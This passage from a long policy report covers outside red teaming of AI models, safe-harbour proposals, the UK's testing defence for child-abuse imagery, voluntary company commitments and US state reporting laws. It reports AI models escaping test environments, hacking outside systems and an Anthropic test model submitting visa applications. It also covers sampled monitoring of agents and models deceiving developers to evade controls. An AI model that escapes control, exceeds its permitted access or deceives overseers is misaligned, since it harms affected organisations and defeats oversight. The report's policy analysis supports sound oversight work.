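Longpre and a larger group of co-authors address this problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws and common rules for the people who look for them. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and include a legal safe harbour. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to all the companies it concerns. Casey Ellis calls for much the same measures in *Safe harbor and the future of AI flaw reporting*, a post for the bug bounty company Bugcrowd. The post draws on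 the history of software security, where outsiders and companies took years to settle on rules for disclosure.

Wider distribution also makes leaks more likely. If 500 companies learn how an attack works before anyone has fixed the model, one careless employee can leak it to criminals. A coordinator could send the full prompts to the four developers and tell the other companies only what kind of failure to watch for.

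### The Copyright Office says no

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from Section 1201. In the round that ended in October 2024, AI researchers asked for permission to break technical locks for research on "trustworthiness", including tests for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output. Boucher, an independent researcher who had documented a case, wrote to the office in support, saying that the lack of clear protection discouraged people like him from red teaming.

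The U.S. Copyright Office recommends an exemption only if a "preponderance of the evidence" supports it, according to its final rule (2024). It decided that this request did not qualify. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Shira Perlmutter, who then headed the office, accepted that trustworthy AI mattered but found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own online platforms rather than from Section 1201. She thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the office, had taken a different view. Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, said the refusal was no judgement on the research itself, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption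 in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported.

This reasoning applies to most of the student's problems, since an exemption from a rule about breaking digital locks would not reopen her account or change her contract. The decision also helps her a little, because it implies that some common ways of testing a chatbot do not violate Section 1201. For this reason, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes the outcome fairly positively.

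But the centre warns that researchers who break encryption for purposes other than security probably still face legal risk. The law already gives some protection to security research, which may cover the student if she decrypts the app to look for a way into other people's accounts. It may not cover her if she decrypts the app to find out whether the filters treat Polish speakers worse than English speakers.

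### What protection testers have now

The Justice Department announced in 2022 that federal prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. It defined such research as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve safety or security. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy had reassured security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A test for racist answers, for example, may not involve a security flaw.

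HackerOne (2026) tried to fill the gap in legal protection in January with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over authorised research and to support the researcher if a third party does. They can advertise this on their HackerOne profiles. The framework is voluntary, and HackerOne has a commercial reason to promote it because it earns money from companies that invite outside testing. It may still help researchers find out before they start which companies have agreed not to sue.

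According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside research. Some of the red teamers OpenAI chooses work as little as five to ten hours a year, and safety researchers can apply to a separate programme. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers work whose "sole purpose" is to find a reportable vulnerability, and Anthropic expects researchers to do no more than they need to prove the flaw exists. A study that uses thousands of prompts to measure how often a model gives harmful advice does not fit easily within that limit.

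| Protection | If the developer wants to sue | If the developer closes the account | If a prosecutor wants to bring charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal promise proposed by Longpre and colleagues | The developer has agreed not to | No help | Helps only where the charge depends on a lack of permission |
| Technical promise proposed by Longpre and colleagues | No help | The developer reopens honest researchers' accounts | No help |
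| Justice Department policy, 2022 | No help | No help | Federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the CFAA |
| HackerOne's framework, 2026 | Participating companies have agreed not to | Depends on the company | Helps only where the charge depends on a lack of permission |

### When the test itself is a crime

A company cannot exempt outside testers from criminal law. This matters most when testing for sexual images of children, because a successful attack on an image generator creates an illegal image. In Britain, making or possessing such material is illegal whatever the purpose. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says most companies have had to rely on indirect and imperfect ways of checking their models.

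A developer that does not test may also be at legal risk. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) warn that developers, researchers and company representatives can face legal risk just for providing a model that others use to make child sexual abuse material. One author works for the Bavarian office that prosecutes cybercrime.

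On 12 November 2025 the British government proposed authorising chosen organisations to test models and giving them a legal defence if a test produced illegal material. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such images and has them removed, as possible testers. The foundation had acted on 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. The number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but more of them showed the most severe kinds of abuse. The plan also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without the subject's consent.

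Under the scheme described in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), ministers would first write regulations, which Parliament must approve. Ministers would then authorise individual testers, and could attach conditions, charge fees to cover the cost, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The regulations could also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, for an authorised tester to break the conditions. A planned group of experts would advise on preventing leaks, securing the data and protecting the testers' wellbeing.

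The proposal became part of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received royal assent on 29 April. Ministers have been able to make the regulations under section 111 since 29 June, but the section doesn't authorise anyone by itself, and no regulations appear to have followed by early December 2026. Until ministers make them, a developer that runs the forbidden test takes much the same legal risk as before.

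The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for child abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence had not taken effect by late August. According to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence targets offenders who adapt models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. Ofcom, the intelligence agencies and people working to prevent or investigate crime have defences, and the testing regulations could add one for organisations that need to hold such a generator to study it.

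Under the British scheme, the government chooses the testers beforehand, and AISI expects it to choose only a few, whereas the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues want would let anyone test and have their conduct judged later. A student without approval would get no protection under the British scheme. This restriction is easier to justify for illegal images than for fraud, because each additional tester may create and store more of them, and an open invitation would give offenders a ready excuse. However, a few approved organisations may not have time to examine every new model.

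Approved developers would also be free not to test. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the reform but said testing should be compulsory, as Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reported. Ministers would first have to get the authorisations working, because without them a duty to test could require companies to commit a crime.

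The United States has no comparable scheme. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has studied the problem in most detail. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) examines the constitutional limits on prosecutions. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual images that involved no real child and were not legally obscene. The ruling gives testing teams little assurance, because nobody can know in advance whether a model will produce an obscene image or one that resembles a real child.

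Stanford researchers have recommended that Congress let technology companies test their models for child sexual abuse material without fear of prosecution, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Pfefferkorn repeated the call in The New York Times in January 2026, after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had produced sexualised images of people without their consent. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argues that current law does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this frightens companies away from rigorous testing. She asked Congress for immediate hearings. In a passage quoted by Newser, she wrote that the Justice Department protected security researchers only after major hacks by Russian adversaries,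 and that she did not want to wait years again.

Her argument explains why a careful company might hold back from testing. A safe harbour would not force any company to test, but it would remove the excuse that testing is illegal, making it easier for regulators and the public to blame a company that had not tried. As of early December 2026, no bill to create such a safe harbour seems to have attracted much notice. Longpre and colleagues suggest that prosecutors could act sooner by issuing a policy like the 2022 one. But a federal policy would not bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own laws against this material, and a later administration could withdraw it.

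## Voluntary promises made to governments

Governments that want companies to test their models but cannot or do not want to pass a law have often asked for public promises instead. Leading developers have signed three important ones: with the Biden White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

### How a promise is meant to work

A government invites the heads of AI companies to a meeting or summit. The two sides agree on a text and publish it, and each company carries it out in its own way. The text sets no fines, so the government relies on each company's fear of embarrassment. A company that breaks its word may lose customers and staff, and legislators may lose patience with it.

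How much a developer fears losing business over a broken promise depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose an outside red-team exercise costs $2 million, and news of a broken promise would cost the developer $50 million in lost business. If there is a 3 per cent chance that anyone finds out, skipping the exercise has an expected cost of $1.5 million, and breaking the promise stays cheaper until that chance reaches 4 per cent. If the developer had promised to publish the testers' report before each launch, a missing report would be obvious, and the chance of being caught would be close to 100 per cent. Companies have other reasons to test, such as not wanting to hurt anyone, but a promise adds little to those reasons if outsiders can't see whether the company kept it.

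### Eight commitments in 2023

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. Eleven weeks later those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, made eight commitments. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, and Apple signed in July 2024, which brought the total to 16.

Red teaming came first on the list. The companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders attack new models, and to pay particular attention to five areas:

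- help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons
- hacking
- what a model can do when it has access to other software or to physical machines
- a model's ability to copy itself
- bias and discrimination

The red-teaming commitment combined the short and long lists of harms that later divided policymakers. The companies also promised to share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated content and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run it). They also agreed to publish reports on their new models' abilities, limits and safety tests.

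The promises left most decisions to the companies. The companies chose the outside testers, didn't have to give them a minimum amount of time or access, and didn't have to delay a release after a bad result. The red-teaming promise covered only models more powerful overall than the best ones on the market in July 2023, such as GPT-4. That limit mattered less each year because most of the leading companies' later flagship models exceeded it. The promises were to last until a law covered mostly the same issues.

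### Seoul and the safety frameworks

The British and South Korean governments obtained the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four joined later. The signatories came from more countries than the 2023 group and included Zhipu of China, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, Mistral of France and Samsung of South Korea.

The signatories affirmed internal and external red teaming as good practice, but their main promise was to write safety frameworks. In its framework, each company sets out how it will measure severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it will do as a model approaches that level. If it can't keep the risk below that level, it promises not to develop or release the model. The companies were to publish these frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

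A promise to stop is much stronger than a promise to test, but each company sets its own limit. In the earlier example of an uplift study, volunteers who used a model scored 15 marks more on their laboratory plans than those who used only a search engine. A company with a limit of 10 marks would have to hold that model back, while a rival with a limit of 30 could release it without breaking its promise. The companies also agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations only "as appropriate", a phrase that still appears in the policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

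### Did the companies keep their word?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about the eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

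A score based on disclosure can be too low or too high. A bank that spent three months red teaming its chatbot and published nothing would look the same as a bank that had done no testing, while a company could earn credit for describing a hasty test. Companies have some reason to keep the details of how they protect model weights secret, since those details would help a thief. Even so, when a company makes a public promise and keeps the evidence private, people have to trust both the promise and the company's claim to have kept it. Wang and her co-authors recommend that companies proactively disclose how they are meeting each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

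The Seoul promise is easier to check because companies agreed to publish a document by a fixed date. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had signed. The count is little evidence of the frameworks' quality. The one from Elon Musk's xAI, for example, was at first a draft that covered only future models.

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro exposed an ambiguity in the Seoul commitments. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published its safety information weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments, TIME reported. Google replied that it was honouring its public promises. It had called the first version experimental. The commitments did not specify whether opening an experimental model to the public counts as releasing it, and no official was responsible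 for settling the dispute.

Promises can also become less visible when a government changes. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website. Anthropic said it still stood by them. The removal didn't mean that the company had stopped testing, but few people would have known to ask about it if a small group of volunteers hadn't been watching the page.

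### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The third promise came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems. Trump met technology executives for lunch at the White House on 29 September 2026 and signed a short accord with six of them. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier promises, did not sign this one.

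The administration presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The companies had already agreed in August to a voluntary framework for federal testing of their models (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

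webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through the text almost line by line. Each company promises four layers of control:

- **Controls on the model.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure its models do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways".
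- **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls, monitoring and detection are working and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent party makes its own assessment of whether the controls are working.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external checkers, and see that the company makes repairs.

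Banks use a similar arrangement. Lending staff follow rules, a risk department checks them, auditors check the risk department, and a committee of directors hears from all three. The direct line to the directors may be the most useful part. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that, on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, a similar warning should also reach people who do not run the company day to day.

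The outside check is narrower than the red teaming that companies promised in 2023. An auditor is to assess whether controls work "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. For example, if a developer's monitoring software reads one in every 100 sessions in which an AI agent works on the company's computers, an auditor could confirm that rate and pass the software. A red team would try to find out what an agent could do in the other 99 sessions. The accord lets companies hire an "evaluator" instead of an auditor, and an evaluator might well test this, but a company can also choose someone who only inspects the paperwork.

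The accord does not include bias and discrimination among the dangers it names, although the 2023 list did. The signatories set no penalty for breaking it, named nobody to enforce it and did not promise to publish the audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

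Trump also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. None of the four layers gives one company the right to inspect another. The closest commitment is a promise to meet regularly and agree on safety standards and good practice.

| Promise | Signatories | Outside testing | What companies must publish | Deadline |
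|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 7, later 16 | External red teaming of new frontier models | Reports on each major new model | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16, later 20 | External red teaming as good practice; outside evaluations "as appropriate" | A safety framework | February 2025 |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 | An outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls | Nothing in the accord; a timetable for controls under the December deadlines | None at first; dates added in December 2026 |

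### The task force and its deadlines

At the signing, Trump talked about naming about ten people to watch over the enterprise. Within a week, he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also take part, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

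The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026) describes how the task force's leaders divided the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about break-ins, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risks, including how to control models and hold someone accountable for them.

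The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Task force leaders warned companies that slow notification, poor repairs and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, so it is unclear whether they could do more than criticise a company that ignored the warning.

*AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) sets out the first dates for carrying out the accord, which the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each of the six companies is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

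These dates make the promise much easier to check, because on 1 January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditor is. But no date is set for finishing an audit, so a company could hire an auditor in December, get its first report in 2029 and still meet every deadline. The order of the dates is also odd, because companies must have an auditor a month before they must have standards to audit against. This could work well if the auditor helps to expose weak standards early, but otherwise the auditor may have little to examine in the first month.

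Some companies will have to change more than others. NPR noted that some were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Anthropic and OpenAI had outside evaluators working on their premises before the White House set its dates, and those evaluators may satisfy the new requirement. A company with no such arrangement could struggle to find a qualified auditor in four weeks, since few firms do this work, and might hire whichever firm is available.

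### Is a promise better than nothing?

The best argument for voluntary promises is that they can be made quickly, so even a poor one can be useful during the years legislators spend debating a law. The 2023 commitments took 11 weeks from the first White House meeting, whereas the European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The accord came within about two months of the first disclosures that models had escaped from security tests, and the first deadlines followed nine weeks later.

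A promise is also easier to change than a law. Much of the public discussion in 2023 was about what a chatbot might write, and a law that set testing methods that year could have missed agents that break into other companies' computers. The six companies agreed to update their standards as models improve. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. Companies can act unprompted, as OpenAI did when it halted the launch of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. But outsiders don't know how often companies have launched models despite similar concerns.

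Promises can also serve as a first draft of a law. Three months after the 2023 commitments, Biden's executive order turned part of them into a duty to report red-team results. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the White House commitments among the existing building blocks of a federal safety system. The six signatories of the 2026 accord accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Legislators can learn from a trial period which promises are practical, if they can see the results.

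Critics mainly object that the companies are checking their own work. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that self-policing deserves "so much faith" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers, because the public bears the consequences of their unsafe decisions. Amodei and Trump's adviser David Sacks disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu reported.

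A promise can also delay a stronger rule, because companies and officials can point to it when someone proposes a law. It isn't yet clear whether the accord will have this effect. The public seems unlikely to be satisfied with it for long. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

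A government that obtains a promise may be reluctant to expose a failure to keep it. Trump compared the accord to a constitution, so announcing that a signatory had ignored it would embarrass him too. There are also financial ties, since Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports the president. The donation gives critics a reason to want someone outside the White House to judge compliance, though it does not show that the money affected the accord.

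The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) outlines a middle course. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects Clayton to encourage the six companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes rules for its own industry. Clayton knows this model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, where he oversaw the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for American stockbrokers.

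Nguyen thinks that such a body can work but that nobody will trust it if six companies define safety, choose the measurements and judge their own results. He expects the companies to focus on whether AI can improve itself, what cyber and weapons abilities it has, and whether people can control it. National security officials might care more about whether a model can produce secret information, and civil society groups about children or privacy. He would therefore have a national laboratory help decide what to measure, and would add banks, hospitals and public-interest groups as members. If the companies rejected their advice, these members could object in public or appeal to a government overseer.

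Unlike FINRA, the accord does not make membership compulsory. American stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. An AI company that disliked a voluntary body's findings could leave. Congress would probably have to make membership compulsory before the body could punish a large developer.

### When a promise becomes enforceable

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and most American states have similar laws. Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) usual test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something important enough to affect what the customer does. A company's statements must be true even if it had no duty to make them.

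Suppose the bank writes on its website that independent experts attack its chatbot before every update. In March it updates the chatbot without calling the experts, and the new version tells a customer to give her PIN to a thief. No law required the outside test. The bank is in trouble for telling customers about a test that didn't happen, which may have led some of them to use the chatbot. If the bank had written only that it was "committed to safety", a regulator would have a much weaker case, because nobody can say exactly what would make that statement false.

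The same distinction applies to the accord. It would be much easier to prove that a company had no auditor on 1 January, after telling the public that it did, than to prove that its controls are not "robust". The companies wrote in the accord that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, and that each company was committed to them. This would weaken any argument they might make that their promise was to the president and not to customers. The argument would be weaker still for a company that repeated the statement in advertising or in a contract with a business customer. A missed deadline would be harder to punish than a false claim of having done something, because the company could say that it sincerely meant to hire an auditor and ran out of time.

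Enforcement can be slow. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception under Section 5. It obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. State attorneys general can often seek penalties immediately. California's law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum for misleading 40,000 subscribers would be $100 million if a court counted each subscriber as a separate violation.

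The risk to companies may soon increase. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale predicts hearings and subpoenas on how developers test models before release. It advises companies to review their exposure in states with new attorneys general and to make sure their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. An investigator with a subpoena could obtain an audit that the accord lets a company keep private.

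WilmerHale also advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments". The advice is sound, but it suggests a drawback of relying on consumer-protection law. A company that promises three months of outside red teaming and delivers two may face a lawsuit, while a rival that promised nothing faces none. As regulators enforce precise promises more often, careful companies have more reason to replace them with vague ones, unless a law requires every developer to disclose the same facts.

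## Laws that require companies to report their testing

A reporting law leaves testing to the company but requires it to tell the government or the public what it did. Legislators can pass one before anyone agrees on what a good test is, and the officials who enforce it don't need to know how to attack a model. The federal government adopted a reporting requirement in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own reporting laws.

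### Results for Washington

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, noted that the testing and reporting duties in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 rested on the Defense Production Act. This 1950 law lets the president direct private industry for national defence and demand information from companies. Biden could therefore impose the duties without a vote in Congress, but the next president could also drop them without one.

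The duty applied to companies that were developing or planned to develop very powerful models. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, that meant any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer with 20,000 chips, each doing 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 116 days. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly a fifth of the threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

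These companies owed the government records of their training plans, of who held the model weights and how they protected them, and of their red-team results. NIST was to write testing guidelines, and companies would then report how their models performed in tests based on them. In the meantime, according to the text in the Federal Register, they owed "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects:

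- making biological weapons easier to develop, acquire or use
- finding and exploiting software flaws
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- a model's ability to copy or spread itself

The word "any" created a loophole because developers had to hand over results only from tests they had run. A developer could avoid reporting whether its model helped with biological weapons by not testing for it.

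The White House said in January 2024 that it had begun to require companies to report. That September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule, which it never finished, that would have made companies above the threshold notify it every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. President Trump ended the reporting duty on his first day in office, calling it overly burdensome and bad for innovation, CIO Dive reported. The government does not seem to have published any of the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the duty changed how anyone tested.

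### The California bill that failed

While the federal government was collecting reports, California's legislature passed a much stronger bill. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to assess whether its model could cause or enable mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

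The bill set off major lobbying campaigns and a short documentary, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in AI, supported it. Supporters argued that the leading companies had already promised to test for these dangers, so the bill mostly asked them to keep that promise and let someone check. After winning amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

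OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI thought the federal government should set rules about national security. Meta, which let anyone download its models, objected that developers might be held responsible for what other people did with altered copies. Other critics said that there was no profession of AI auditors and no agreed auditing standard. That was a fair point in 2024, though requiring companies to hire auditors is also one of the likelier ways to create such a profession.

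Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This was a reasonable criticism of compute thresholds, but on 29 September 2025 he signed a law with the same compute threshold as the bill.

### What California requires now

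California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, took effect on 1 January 2026. It put into practice a report by experts whom Governor Newsom had convened after vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach".

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a total that includes any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was more than $500 million in the previous year.

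Before launching a model, a large developer must have published a framework that explains how it decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk and how it uses outsiders to assess it. The developer writes the framework itself but must then follow it. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

California's frontier AI law requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the day it launches a new model. The report must list basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state how far third-party evaluators were involved, as Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains. They only have to describe the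 outsiders' role "if any", in the words of Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so a developer can comply by reporting that it used none. Developers that already publish this information in a system card, the safety document usually released with a new model, don't have to write it again.

The company may also be using the model internally, perhaps months before releasing it. It normally has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from that use every three months. The public does not see those summaries.

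A developer that discovers a serious incident has 15 days to report it to the same office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

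Two other clauses may matter more than the fine. One prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a report that leaves out a bad result can break the law even if it completes every required section. The other protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, so a red team employee who sees the company hide a finding can go to the attorney general. Outside contractors may not have the same protection.

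SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A developer could therefore publish a fully compliant report without testing for fraud or discrimination.

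The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers stolen weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 probably would not have qualified, since nobody was hurt, the damage was small and Anthropic found no concealment. A reporting deadline also would not have helped with the January break-in that Anthropic discovered only in August, because the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident.

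### New York copies California, mostly

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version required reports and also prohibited developers from releasing a model they judged to carry an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, only after the legislature agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it placed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the whole article, as the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows.

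New York's amended RAISE Act takes most of its definitions and publishing duties from California's law and has the same compute threshold. It now uses revenue instead of computing costs to decide who counts as a large developer, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says narrows the group. The amendments also removed the prohibition on release and the duty to undergo outside audits. The original penalties were up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final maximums are $1 million and $3 million.

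New York is stricter in some ways. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Large developers must file disclosure statements and pay fees, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Over time, the office could matter more than the shorter deadline, because it will have a budget and a reason to learn the subject, and its rules could set how much detail a test summary must contain. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

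### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois became the third state with such a law, and the first to require outside audits, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

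Much of the Illinois law follows the other two. Developers must publish a framework and report serious incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. An earlier version of California's SB 53 also required yearly audits, but only from 2030, to give what another California State Assembly analysis called "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Legislators removed the clause before the final vote.

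| State | Outside testers | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Highest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Describe their role, if any | 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York | Describe their role, if any | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Describe their role and hire a yearly auditor | 72 hours | Rises for repeat violations | January 2027; audits from 2028 |

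Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the bill as a move from disclosure to verification. That is partly right, but as under the White House accord, the auditor largely checks a company against rules the company wrote itself, so the audit catches false statements but may miss a weak test.

### Full compliance, weak tests

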